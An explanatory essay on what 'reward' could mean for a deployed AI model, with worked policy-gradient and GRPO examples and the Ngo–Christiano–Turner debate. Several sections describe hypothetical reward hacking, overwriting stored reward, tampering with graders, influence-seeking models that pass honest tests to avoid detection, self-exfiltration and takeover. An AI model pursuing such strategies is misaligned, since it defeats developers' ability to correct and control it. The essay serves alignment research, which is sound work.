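# What "reward" could mean to a deployed AI model: reward* and the concept it requires

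## What is reward during training, and what does the model see of it?

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, some procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the model so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first train them to predict text (pretraining) and then use reinforcement learning to make them better at tasks such as programming, where a computer can check much of the result.

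Researchers who study the risks of such training often ask whether a model could come to want reward, in the sense of choosing actions because it expects reward from them. Developers compute reward to train the model, but once it is deployed to users, often nobody does, and it is unclear what it would mean to want a number that doesn't exist. It therefore helps to understand first what reward does during training.

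### One coding episode

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), use a simplified coding case. The reward is the number of test cases that the model's program passes, plus a score from a reward model, a second neural network that rates outputs. The figures below are invented to illustrate the case.

The model receives a description of a function to write and the files the function belongs in. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time until it stops. Some of that text may be commands, which run on a computer and return their output to the model. The policy is the trained network, seen as a rule that turns what it has received so far into probabilities for what to do next.

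Then the grader runs. Eight of ten tests pass and the reward model gives 0.6, so the reward is 8.6. The training software logs this number for engineers and passes it to the code that computes the update. Suppose the model also made three other attempts at this task, with rewards of 7.0, 7.0 and 9.4. The average of the four is 8.0, which can serve as the baseline, a value the algorithm subtracts from each reward before using it. The attempt with 8.6 then counts as +0.6, and the two with 7.0 count as −1.0 each, even though their rewards were positive. The update then changes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network.

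The whole attempt is one episode. *Fitness-Seekers* (Mallen, Redwood Research, 2026) defines an episode as a set of actions that share reward, which need not match one transcript. If developers also train the model to check its own code for mistakes, and score the check separately, the check is a second episode even though it directly follows the first. Work from several transcripts can also share a single reward and so form one episode.

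### The update

The simplest form of the update, which textbooks call a policy gradient, is this:

change in weights = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the action

In symbols, the update is Δθ = α (R − b) ∇θ log πθ(a | s), where θ is the weights, α is the learning rate (a small number that sets the step size), R is the reward, b is the baseline, and πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The gradient points in the direction in weight space that increases the action's log-probability fastest, and this direction doesn't depend on the reward. The reward only scales the step, and reverses it when the reward is below the baseline.

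A policy with two possible actions, A and B, is small enough to work by hand. Its only weights are two logits, raw scores that a formula called softmax turns into probabilities:

P(A) = exp(logit of A) / [exp(logit of A) + exp(logit of B)]

Both logits start at 0, so each action has probability 0.50. For softmax, the derivative of log P(A) is 1 − P(A) = 0.5 with respect to A's logit and −P(B) = −0.5 with respect to B's. The policy samples A. The reward is 1, the baseline is 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, so A's logit changes by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = +0.05 and B's by −0.05. The probability of A is now 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1)), or about 0.525.

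If the reward stays at 1 and the baseline is also 1, the multiplier is zero and nothing changes. If the baseline is 2, the multiplier is −1 and the probability of A falls to about 0.475. So the same reward for the same action can make that action more likely, less likely or neither, depending on the baseline. Adding 100 to every reward and to the baseline would not change the trained model, so the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary.

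For a language model, the action is a long sequence of tokens, and the log-probability of the sequence is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. In general, an algorithm reinforces each action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that come after it, usually with later rewards discounted. But Mallen notes in *Fitness-Seekers* that the standard practice with language models is to give one reward at the end of the episode. Without discounting, every token then has the same return, so the token that fixed the bug gets the same multiplier as the token that misspelled a comment.

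### What reaches the model

During the episode, the policy receives the task, the files and the output of its commands, but usually not the score of 8.6. The grader produces that score after the last token, and it goes to the update code. The next episode starts from a fresh prompt with no record of the score.

Sam Ringer's essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) describes training from the model's point of view, pretending for illustration that the model is conscious. The model wakes in an environment with no memories, takes a number of actions and falls unconscious. It is never given anything, but when it wakes again, still with no memories, its cognition has been slightly altered so that some actions come more readily than before.

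There are exceptions, and they matter for how far Ringer's description reaches.

- Many algorithms train a value function, or critic, alongside the policy. The critic predicts future reward, so reward is the very thing it learns from. The policy still acts without receiving reward, though in some designs the two share weights, and what the critic learns then shapes the policy's internals as well. In systems that plan ahead, the planner may consult the critic to rank plans. *Reward Function Design* points out that such a system relies on a learned approximation of reward, and that the two come apart in situations unlike those of training.
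- A decision transformer takes a desired amount of reward as part of its input and generates actions to match. Here reward, or at least a figure for it, plainly does enter the model.
- Developers can put a score in the text that the model reads. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test setting with a field named "reward", which the experimenters also renamed to words such as "score" or "cost". Less artificially, a coding model that runs the tests itself reads how many passed, and so learns a large part of its reward before the grader has run.

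A number in the prompt is text like any other. It influences the weights only if the update code uses the same number, which the model generally can't check.

### From the task to the weights

Between a finished piece of work and a changed network lies a chain of causes. In the coding episode it runs as follows.

| Link | In the coding episode | How it can part from the link before |
|---|---|---|
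| Task done | The function does what the user wanted | |
| Judged done | The tests pass and the reward model rates the code well | A test contains an error, or the code only returns the answers that the tests expect |
| Score computed | The grader returns 8.6 | The script that adds up the parts has a bug |
| Score stored | 8.6 stands in the log and in the memory that the update code reads | Some process overwrites a copy |
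| Weights changed | The attempt becomes more probable | The baseline equals the reward, or the algorithm caps the step |

In ordinary training, these links nearly always agree. Working code passes the tests, passing the tests produces a high score, the software stores the score it computed, and the higher the score, the more the weight update raises the probability of that attempt.

The first gap is the most common. Models find ways to pass tests without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. Alex Turner, in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* (2025), argues that almost all the cases observed so far are of this kind, such as a program with the answers to the unit tests written into it. The later gaps require a software fault or deliberate tampering. At the last link, the size of the change is not simply proportional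 to the score. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, limits how far one step may move an action's probability, usually to around 20 per cent according to Mallen, and beyond that point extra reward produces no extra reinforcement.

Even "score stored" could mean either the number in the log file or the number that the update code reads. A model that raised only the logged number would gain nothing in training. But Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a model that cared only about the logged number could still do very well in training if its best available way to raise that number was to pass the tests, because passing the tests raises both numbers. A model can therefore do well in training with a goal that isn't about anything that causes the weights to change.

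### Selection by reward and pursuit of reward

Ringer thinks the usual comparison between reinforcement learning and animal training is misleading. In that comparison, a dog sits, gets a biscuit, and sits again because it likes biscuits. Ringer compares reinforcement learning to selective breeding instead. Suppose you ask a hundred dogs to sit, breed the ones that do, and kill the rest. After enough generations, you have dogs that sit on command, though no dog ever ate a biscuit. On this view, reward selects parameters and does not act as an incentive.

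The breeding picture is also flawed, as a commenter on Ringer's essay pointed out. Training makes small changes to the model it has, rather than picking the best of all possible models. If models with low reward lie between the current model and one with very high reward, there may be no path to the high-reward model, and its high reward alone then does not move training toward it.

Turner had drawn much the same distinction a few months earlier in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), with a sharper definition. He defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward, so getting a lot of reward isn't enough to qualify. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove its associations with pleasure, and imagines a person pressing a button whenever a robot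 puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computation led to the tidying, such as a habit of grabbing any rubbish that comes into view. If the robot later learns what the button does, this gives it no motive to seize the button, because its training so far hasn't strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of button presses.

Turner agrees that training selects for models that get high reward, but denies that such models will therefore pursue reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans, who mostly pursue other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

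This seems right as a point about definitions, since nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning requires the models it trains to pursue reward. *Physics of RL* (2026) gives the limiting case of a model that has memorised a look-up table of good actions for every training environment. It would earn top scores without representing reward at all.

Ringer's further argument is weaker. He writes that since the model never sees reward, it should be obvious that no learned goal will be to get more of it. But people have goals about things they never observe, such as their reputation after death, and a language model can know of reward without receiving any. In 2022 Turner assumed that a system early in reinforcement learning would not yet know about reward, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. He withdrew this assumption in his 2025 follow-up, because pretraining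 gives language models the concept before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI has since reported that, over the course of some reinforcement learning, its o3 and later models came to reason more about how their environments reward or grade them.

Whether training tends to produce models that pursue reward is thus a disputed empirical question. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied under Turner's 2022 essay that for a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so he expects gradient descent to favour the first approach over time. Neither he nor Turner thinks the meaning of the word "reward" settles the question.

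### Reward outside training: reward*

Suppose a model does pursue reward and is now deployed, with no grader running and no update to come. Mallen and Shlegeris ask what a model that seeks only "reward on the episode" does when its picture of the world contains no such reward, and they call the ambiguity genuine. The model can't be pursuing the number that the update uses, because there is no such number. If it still has a goal of this sort, the goal must be about something else that matched reward in training and still exists in deployment.

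Reward* is any quantity that equals reward on training episodes and also has a value outside training, so that a goal could be about it there. It doesn't have to be a physical number, and nobody has to have ever computed it outside training. More than one quantity fits this definition, because many functions agree on a finite set of training episodes and differ elsewhere.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* describes deliberately training a model to care about a "score" that the developer sets. During reinforcement learning, the same function computes the score and the reward. In deployment, the developer fixes the score at its maximum whatever the model does, so that the model gains nothing by pursuing it. The proposal avoids tying the score to a number in a database.

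Another candidate is the result that the training grader would return if someone ran it. If the deployed coding model writes a faulty program, the grader might return 3.2 while the developer's score is at its maximum. The two were equal on every training episode, so a model could have behaved identically in training whichever one it cared about.

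## Why does "reward" have no settled meaning once training stops?

A deployed model that pursued reward would need a substitute for it because of a short argument.

1. What makes a number reward is its role in training: the training algorithm uses it to set the direction and size of an update.
2. When a developer deploys a model without training it further, no number has this role.
3. So in such a deployment, the phrase "the reward of this episode" does not refer to any number.

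The argument is valid, and premise 2 only describes the case, so any doubt has to be about premise 1. You could instead define reward as whatever the grader returns, whether or not an update uses it. Deployed sessions would then have a reward if developers ran a grader on them, which they might do just to monitor quality. But whether a score counts as a reward does seem to depend on its role in training. Suppose developers run two graders during training and connect only one of them to the update. Most people would call the connected grader's output the reward and the other's a metric, even if the two programs were identical.

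### No value, zero, or a hypothetical value

If nobody grades an episode, you could say that it has no reward, that its reward is whatever a grader would have given it, or that its reward is zero. All three answers have some appeal. Similarly, you could say that a house that isn't for sale has no price, or you could estimate what it would sell for, but hardly anyone would say that its price is zero. Zero is a more natural answer for reward because software often fills an empty field with a zero.

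The answers can lead to different behaviour. Suppose a model cares only about reward and believes that its developer will train on the current session with probability q, and that its work would then score R.

- If ungraded sessions have no value, only the possibility of training counts, and the model picks the work with the highest R. If q is 0, it has nothing to go on.
- If ungraded sessions count as zero, the model picks the work with the highest expected reward, q × R.
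- If ungraded sessions have the value they would have received from the grader, the model picks the work with the highest R, even when q is 0.

As long as q is above zero and the model can't affect it, the model would choose the same work under all three rules. Its choice can depend on the rule when its actions change q. Suppose careful work would score 8 and leave q at 0.01, while strange work would score 6 but attract the developer's attention and raise q to 0.5. A model that counts ungraded sessions as zero gets an expected score of 0.08 for the careful work and 3.0 for the strange work, so it does the strange work. Under either of the other two rules, it would do the careful work.

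If we subtract 10 from every reward, the scores become −2 and −4 and the expected rewards become −0.02 and −2.0, so the model that counts ungraded sessions as zero switches to the careful work. But training would have produced exactly the same network if the baseline had shifted to match. A model that treats "no grade" as zero is therefore assuming a zero point that training did not determine.

Every training episode has a grade, so none can show which of the three answers is right. Choosing an answer extends the concept of reward to cases its original use didn't cover.

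The hypothetical answer also requires further choices. In the coding example, most of the reward came from passing tests, but a user who asks for a function usually supplies no tests. The developer could still run the reward model on the result, but the rest of the reward depends on which tests somebody would have written.

### What the number means during training

Even in training, a reward carries less information than it appears to. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same prompt several times, and the algorithm converts each attempt's reward into an advantage, the number that actually multiplies the gradient:

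advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four attempts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Now suppose that the grader had returned 5, 3, 3 and 5. The mean is 4, the standard deviation is 1, and the advantages are again +1, −1, −1 and +1. The two sets of rewards produce the same update. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, so in practice the match is very close rather than exact.)

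More generally, multiplying all the rewards in a group by any positive number and adding any constant doesn't change the advantages. A failure gets a reward of 3 in one of these groups, while a success gets a reward of 1 in the other.

The effect of a given reward also depends on how the other attempts went. The table shows the advantage of a passing attempt when a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. The advantages in the last column are not divided by the standard deviation.

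| Attempts that pass, out of eight | Advantage of a pass in GRPO | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | +0.88 |
| 4 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | +0.13 |
| 8 | undefined | 0 |

When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) describes a version of GRPO that discards such groups, so neither perfect success nor total failure changes the weights. These groups are fairly common. In the paper's experiments, the hardest prompts contributed to an update on an average of 2.14 steps per training run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts.

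### Variants that leave out the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises the division because it gives questions unequal weight. Rewards for very easy and very hard questions have a small standard deviation, so dividing by it makes their advantages larger. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), subtracts the mean without dividing. RLOO ("reinforce leave-one-out") doesn't divide either. It compares each attempt with the average of the others, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that for J attempts this gives the Dr. GRPO advantage multiplied by J/(J − 1).

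Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the scale of the rewards matters again. The rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 give advantages of ±0.5 and the rewards 5, 3, 3, 5 give ±1, so the second set gives a gradient twice as large. Adding a constant to every reward still changes nothing, and scale matters only for the balance between tasks. In a simple policy gradient, halving the learning rate cancels the effect of doubling the rewards for every task. But doubling only the coding rewards gives coding more influence over the weights relative to other tasks.

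The choice of algorithm also changes what training optimizes, even when the rewards stay the same. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives this for pass-or-fail rewards and large groups. If p is the model's success rate on a prompt, Dr. GRPO increases the average of p, while GRPO increases the average of 2 arcsin √p. Both averages are highest when the model solves every prompt, but they weight improvements differently. Raising the success rate on a prompt from 1 to 2 per cent adds as much to Dr. GRPO's average as raising it from 50 to 51 per cent. In GRPO's average, the first improvement counts about four times as much as the second.

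Developers choose between these formulas for practical reasons, not to settle what reward means. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), for instance, reports that leaving out the division improved scores for faithfully expressing uncertainty by 0.06 on average, so its later experiments leave it out. But a model that wanted "whatever training increases" would have to make different trade-offs between tasks depending on which formula its developer had picked.

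Reward does have meaning during training. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, but so are those of the Celsius scale, and we can still use Celsius to tell which of two days was warmer. For attempts at the same task, all these formulas agree on which attempt did better, and a model choosing between two ways to write a function needs only that ranking. The arbitrary zero causes trouble when the model has to compare a graded episode with an ungraded one, which can happen in deployment.

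### Ngo's objection and Christiano's reply

In 2022, the AI researcher Richard Ngo criticised work on AI risk that focused on models learning the goal of getting high reward. He wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the Alignment Forum, that reward isn't a very natural concept, that it "doesn't apply outside training", and that within training it depends on the particular algorithm.

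The formulas above support the claim about algorithms, but the meaning of "reward" depends on training in more ways than they show. Redwood Research distinguishes a model that pursues the reward of the whole episode from one that pursues the return on its current action. If an episode gives a reward of 5 early on and 1 at the end, a late action belongs to an episode with a total reward of 6 but has a return of 1. The developer's training setup determines which of these numbers reinforces the action.

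Paul Christiano replied under Ngo's post that reward does make sense outside training if developers train on random samples of deployment. The reward of a deployed episode is then the score it would receive if the developers sampled it.

To see why this is a good reply, suppose a developer serves 10,000 coding sessions in a day. That night it draws 100 of them at random, grades them and trains on the results. Session 4,217 isn't among them. To say what it would have scored, you only need to imagine that the random draw had included it. The session, the user and the grader all stay the same, and the grader ran that night on similar sessions. This is an ordinary kind of question, like asking what a tax inspector would have found in a return that nobody audited.

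With random sampling, the model also doesn't need to decide whether an undrawn session has no reward, a reward of zero or a hypothetical one. The draw doesn't depend on what happens in a session, so the model can't affect q, and all three rules lead to the same work.

This reply narrows the original argument but doesn't refute it. Premise 2 is about deployment without further training, so it doesn't cover a developer who still trains on a sample of sessions. The reply also recovers only the raw reward. GRPO needs several attempts at the same prompt to compute an advantage, and a user's session provides only one. To say how strongly the session would have changed the weights, you would also have to specify how the developer gets the other attempts.

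Christiano argued that in deployments with no sampling, a model may not be able to tell whether its developer will train on a session, so it would be natural for it to aim for high reward on the assumption that the developer will. Even where training is obviously not happening, he sees many plausible ways to extend the concept of reward, and he expects nearly all of them to lead to a model that seizes power. His conclusion is about danger, but by granting that many extensions are possible, he concedes a good deal about the meaning of reward. When Alex Turner raised a case in which the laboratory no longer exists, Christiano agreed that reward is ambiguous in some situations, but said it has a clear interpretation for a typical deployment episode.

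### Training on deployment data in practice

How widely the reply applies depends on how developers train their models. Christiano wrote in 2022 that developers already trained on samples of deployment. Ngo was partly responding to Ajeya Cotra's essay on AI takeover. Cotra didn't find the argument from undefined reward compelling because she expected continuous online training, in which a model keeps learning while people use it.

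Some developers have since described training of this kind. The company behind the code editor Cursor said in September 2025 that it used reinforcement learning on users' responses to its autocomplete suggestions, and released new versions of the model to users several times a day to collect fresh data. This is close to Christiano's case, because the grade comes from users' reactions during ordinary use.

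OpenAI's use of ratings fits less well. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered users, and explained in May 2025 that the update had included an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users decide which conversations to rate, presumably the ones that pleased or annoyed them. Asking what an unrated conversation would have scored therefore means imagining a user behaving differently, which is much less definite than imagining a different random draw. The model can also influence whether a user reacts at all, so q is no longer fixed and the three answers can again lead to different recommendations.

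Other uses of deployment data give an episode no reward. A developer may collect conversations and train a later model to predict their text, as in pretraining. The conversations then change the later model's weights, but no grader has scored them.

The argument holds fully for deployments that no training process can reach, such as a copy of an open-weight model on a private laptop with no network connection. The developer never sees the session, so it could not have been sampled for grading. To give the session a reward, you would have to suppose that the developer had access to it, was still training this model, and used a particular version of its grader. Nothing about the session or its history determines those choices. By contrast, if a developer samples a product's sessions at random and grades them with a fixed procedure, "the reward of this episode" has a clear meaning even for the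 sessions it never samples.

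## Which quantities could take the place of reward?

One candidate for reward* is the score a session would have received if the developer had randomly selected it for scoring. In his reply to Ngo, Christiano wrote that "reward" could also extend to ungraded episodes through its physical implementation, through the selection that weight updates carry out, by conditioning on an unlikely event, or through a causal counterfactual. Other writers have added further distinctions, and six quantities come up often enough to need separate definitions.

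Let e be an episode, which consists of the task, the model's actions and their results. If e was a training episode, let R(e) be its reward.

### A stored number

stored number = contents of memory location m when the update code reads it

During training, the grader's result of 8.6 goes into m and the update code reads it from there, so the stored number equals R(e). But the stored number is defined only by a place and a time. If the developer stops training and leaves the machines on, m keeps the number from the last training episode, and a customer's session does not change it.

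It also matters which location m is. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research describes a model that seeks the number used in the weight update. If this model found a bug that let it overwrite that number, it would do so even if the tests failed and the log showed a low reward. A model that sought the number in the log would overwrite the log instead. A further problem is how a learned goal could be about one location rather than another.

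### The output of the training grader

grader output = G(e), where G is the program that graded the training episodes

A program has a definite output for a given input even if nobody runs it, just as 7,919 × 6,133 has a definite value even if nobody has multiplied it out. So G(e) can exist for a deployed session if the session supplies everything G needs, including the tests. A model might care about this value, or it might care about the number produced when somebody runs G. In the second case, it has a reason to get G run.

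Suppose the model could replace the grader with a program that always returns 10. The swap would gain it a 10 if its goal is a high score from whatever program currently does the grading, but nothing if its goal is a high score from G as it stood in training. With either goal, it could still gain by tampering with the input, for example by exchanging the test files for easier ones.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define the grader more broadly still, counting a reward model during training, a grader in an evaluation and a monitor in deployment. On this definition, a customer's session has a grader whenever it is monitored. When there is no grader, they call the approval that the model was tracking "undefined".

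### The score if sampled

sampled score = the reward e would have received if the developer had drawn it for training

Christiano finds it natural for a model to care about the reward an episode would get if it were used for training. In the same discussion, Cotra could easily imagine being an AI system that asks "How much reward would this episode get if it were sampled for training?"

Christiano's list contains two versions of the question. In the counterfactual version, you keep the world as it is and change only whether the draw selects the episode for training. In the conditional version, you suppose that the episode is in fact part of training and revise your other beliefs to fit. Both versions give the same answer when the draw is random, because it is then independent of everything else about the session.

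The counterfactual and conditional versions give different results when the model has strong evidence that nobody is training on it. Suppose it reads that its developer went bankrupt last year. The counterfactual version leaves the developer bankrupt, so nobody is there to sample the session for training, and it is unclear what score the session would get. The conditional version assumes the session is part of training, in which case the news is probably false and the session is probably a test with an invented backstory. The score is then whatever the session would get in such a test.

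### Fit with what training reinforced

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) lists hypotheses about the goals of an imagined future model called Agent-3. Under the hypothesis about reward, Agent-3 might try to get reinforced, or it might try to act in ways that the training process would reinforce if it were still running. Kokotajlo notes that the difference between these goals matters once training is over, and when the model can edit the code that evaluates and reinforces it. A model that wants to get reinforced has a reason to edit that code, but a model with the other goal doesn't, because editing it wouldn't change what the original process would have reinforced.

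To put a number on this second goal, you could average the rewards of past episodes and give more weight to the ones that resemble the present case:

fit(e) = w₁R(e₁) + w₂R(e₂) + …

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are training episodes. The weights w measure how similar each one is to e, and they add up to 1. If e is itself a training episode, all the weight is on e, so its fit equals its reward.

Suppose a deployed model writes a fast, well-organised function that silently skips malformed dates. Its style resembles that of a training episode with a reward of 9, and its error handling resembles that of an episode with a reward of 4. If style gets a weight of 0.8, the fit is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.0. If error handling gets the weight of 0.8 instead, the fit is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0. The past rewards are the same in both calculations, and they don't determine how much each kind of similarity should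 count.

### Effect on selection

effect = P(model acts this way after the update) − P(model acts this way before it)

In the earlier two-action example, a reward of 1 raised the probability of action A from 0.50 to 0.525, an effect of +0.025. When no update follows, the effect is exactly zero. Unlike the zero of the reward scale, this zero is not arbitrary, so a model that cared about its effect on the weights would have a principled way to compare graded sessions with ungraded ones.

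Strictly speaking, the effect is not a reward*, because it doesn't equal reward in training. For example, an attempt that scores exactly the baseline has an effect of zero, even if its reward was not zero. But attempts at the same task rank in broadly the same order by effect as by reward, up to the limit that algorithms such as PPO put on a single step. This match is close enough that a model could pursue the effect and do well.

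Weight updates are also only part of selection, since developers test their models and decide which to release. Mallen at Redwood Research describes a "deployment influence seeker", which wants to shape what the AI does in deployment by whatever means, even if that means getting less reward. He uses an "honest test" to contrast it with the usual reward-seeker, which wants reward on the current episode. In this test, developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. The reward-seeker accepts, even though it knows the developers will then try to remove that tendency, while the influence seeker declines the offer to avoid being noticed. If selection continues throughout deployment, "influence in deployment" has to specify a time, and a reply in the comments on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests replacing it with influence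 at a particular time t.

### The task judged done

judged done = whether the person or program that checks the work accepts it

In training, this judgement comes just before the score and largely determines it. If the grader only passes or fails an attempt, the judgement and the score are equal. Otherwise, the judgement has to come in degrees to match the score.

Mallen counts a goal of this kind as reward-seeking if it is very close to reward in the chain of causes, as "performing well according to the training criteria" is. He excludes narrower habits, such as writing the expected answer into the code when a test is faulty, which he would call reward hacking. In their earlier essay, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, he and Shlegeris expect a goal such as "code passes test cases" to carry over straightforwardly to deployment, where a customer's code can also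 pass tests.

A model with such a goal might not think about reward at all. In one of Mallen's examples, the model thinks of itself as a helpful assistant that follows instructions as intended, but training has taught it that users want whatever gets rewarded. It would mostly behave like a reward-seeker, though it might behave better if somebody convinced it that the user didn't want the rewarded thing.

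### How much of the work counts

A model can care about any of these quantities for one action, one episode or many episodes. Besides models that seek reward on the episode and models that seek influence, Mallen describes a "return-on-the-action seeker", which cares only about the return on its current action. In the usual setup for language models, where the only reward comes at the end of the episode, it behaves the same as a model that seeks reward on the episode. Mallen thinks it may still be safer, because it could hardly take over with a single action.

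At the other extreme, a model may care about reward for every copy that shares its weights. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) gives a reason to expect this early in reinforcement learning. Pretraining text refers to an AI in the singular, by the model's name, and developers train all copies into a single character, so the model's idea of itself may extend beyond one session. For near-future reward-seekers, the essay gives one writer's tentative estimates: 55 per cent for models that want reward only on the current episode, and 45 per cent for models with the broader goal (25 for those that act strategically in training to protect it and 20 for those that don't).

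Reward can also be comparative. Under GRPO, an attempt gains if the other attempts at the same prompt do worse, so training would favour a model that found a way to sabotage them. Mallen lists such "zero-sum" reward seekers as a further possibility. A customer's session usually has no other attempts, so "reward relative to the others" is usually undefined there too.

### Three situations

Suppose a customer asks a deployed model to write a function. In the first situation, the developer keeps its training machines running but grades no sessions and does no further training. In the second, the developer grades a random 1% of sessions and trains the model on them.

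The third is based on a case Turner put to Christiano. The model copies its network and activations to a server elsewhere, and then the original laboratory blows up. The memory that held the reward is gone, and no algorithm is training the copy. Turner asked what the reward would be for this episode. To keep the comparison simple, suppose the copy then takes on a similar coding task.

| Quantity | Customer's task, no grading | Same task, one session in 100 sampled | Copy running elsewhere, training machines destroyed |
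|---|---|---|---|
| Stored number | Exists but holds an old value. Only overwriting it would raise it. | Exists. High-scoring code raises it if the developer draws the session. Overwriting could raise it in any session. | Does not exist. Nothing raises it. |
| Grader output | Exists as G(e) if there are tests, though nobody computes it. Code that G would score highly raises it. | Exists, and the developer computes it for one session in 100. High-scoring code raises it. | Exists as G(e) if there are tests, though the copy may be unable to run G. Code that G would score highly raises it. |
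| Score if sampled | No clear value as a counterfactual. Exists in the conditional version, where code that a likely training grader would favour raises it. | Exists for every session. High-scoring code raises it. Getting drawn does not. | No value as a counterfactual. Exists in the conditional version, where doing well in a staged disaster raises it. |
| Fit with training | Exists. Code that resembles well-rewarded code raises it. | Exists. The same code raises it. | Exists for coding, where the same code raises it. Unclear for the escape, which resembles little in training. |
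| Effect on selection | Exists. The effect on the weights is zero. Getting the session into training with a score above the baseline would raise it. | Exists. A score above the baseline raises it if the developer draws the session. | Exists. The effect on the weights is zero. The copy could raise it by training itself, and could gain influence by making more copies. |
| Task judged done | Exists if the customer checks the code. Working code raises it, and so does code that only looks right. | Exists. The same code raises it, and for a drawn session the grader must accept it too. | Exists if somebody gives the copy work and checks it. Working or convincing code raises it. |

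With sampling, code that scores well raises all six quantities, at least on average. The average effect on the weights is small. If one session in a hundred is drawn, and a drawn session would raise the probability of some behaviour by 0.025, the expected effect of a session is 0.00025. But a model that cared only about this effect would still have a reason to write high-scoring code. The developer would therefore have trouble telling from a model's code which of the six quantities it cared about, unless the model saw a chance to tamper with something.

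Without grading, good code no longer affects the stored number or the weights, but it still raises the other quantities. For the copied model, even which quantities exist depends on how you read the definitions.

Christiano agreed that Turner's case was ambiguous and added that models might deliberately steer towards such situations. But he didn't think that differences between the extensions of "reward" undermined his argument, because he expected nearly all the extensions to lead to the same outcome.

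### Do the readings lead to the same result?

Christiano is referring to the result in which the model seizes power. Cotra had made a similar but conditional claim in the essay Ngo was criticising. She wrote that once a system is powerful enough and human knowledge and control have eroded enough, an uprising or coup seems to maximise reward under most interpretations of the word.

The reason is easy to see for several of the six quantities. People can reset a stored number, change the grader, retire a model or decide that a task isn't done. A model that controlled the machines and the people who judge its work could prevent this and keep these quantities at their maximum. Similarly, if the model takes control of the grader during an episode, the grader would have given that episode the top sampled score had anyone sampled it.

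Ngo replied with four readings that he thought would lead elsewhere.

- A model that wants the highest possible proportion of the available reward might rewrite the training algorithm to look only one step ahead, get a perfect reward for one step, and stop.
- A model that wants to avoid low rewards on the specific computers used in training might destroy those computers and stop.
- A model that wants to impress the critic (the network that predicts reward) might rewrite the critic so that its output is always high, and stop.
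- A model that wants high reward for itself in this episode might seek power but never copy itself, and eventually lose coherence.

He didn't consider any of these particularly likely. His point was that getting reward by taking over the training setup is different in kind from getting it by doing tasks. He argued that the claim that a model trained on tasks will generalise to takeovers is a specific hypothesis that needs support.

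Christiano answered that in all four examples the model grabs power and does something bad in deployment, even if it doesn't care about keeping the power. He expected that training the model not to do this would produce one that grabs power and holds it. He also thought Ngo's hypothesis already had support. Human evaluations don't perfectly track whether a task was done, so in many training episodes a model that cares about the evaluation outscores one that cares only about the task. A model that cares about the evaluation also has a reason to control what the evaluators see.

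Ngo doubted the step about retraining. He wrote that retraining on a handful of real takeover attempts would have little effect compared with the rest of training, and might only teach the model specific rules such as "don't take over datacenters".

I think Christiano is right that all four examples begin with a loss of control, but calling the outcomes "the same result" obscures an important difference. A developer can rebuild a destroyed cluster but may not be able to recover from a model that keeps power indefinitely. Christiano acknowledged that models might grab power in non-catastrophic ways, which would give people a chance to correct course.

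Fit with past training is a harder case for Christiano than any of Ngo's four. Past training has already set the standard, so the model can't seize control of it. A takeover also doesn't resemble well-rewarded work, unless training rewarded takeovers or the model's sense of similarity is very strange. Christiano's closest reply is that if a deployed model stops doing anything equivalent to maximising reward, people will probably rate its behaviour worse and train on those episodes to correct it. That may well happen with a customer's coding task, but it can't happen to a copy whose developer is gone, and it doesn't show in either case that the model would seek power. Christiano also conceded that goals far upstream of reward, which he called a "soup of heuristics", don't lead to takeover in the same way.

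Mallen's types are further evidence against easy convergence, since they differ in how soon developers would notice them. A model that wants reward on the episode would, in theory, reveal itself in an honest test, while an influence seeker would pass the same test and be deployed. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) makes the general point that identical behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

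The scope of the goal may matter more than which of the six quantities the model pursues. According to *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, a model that cares only about the current episode has to take over within that episode or bargain with copies that have different interests. A model that cares about all its copies would probably cooperate with them and might hide its aims until deployment. Ngo later said that his objection was to this broader goal and that he found the narrower one plausible.

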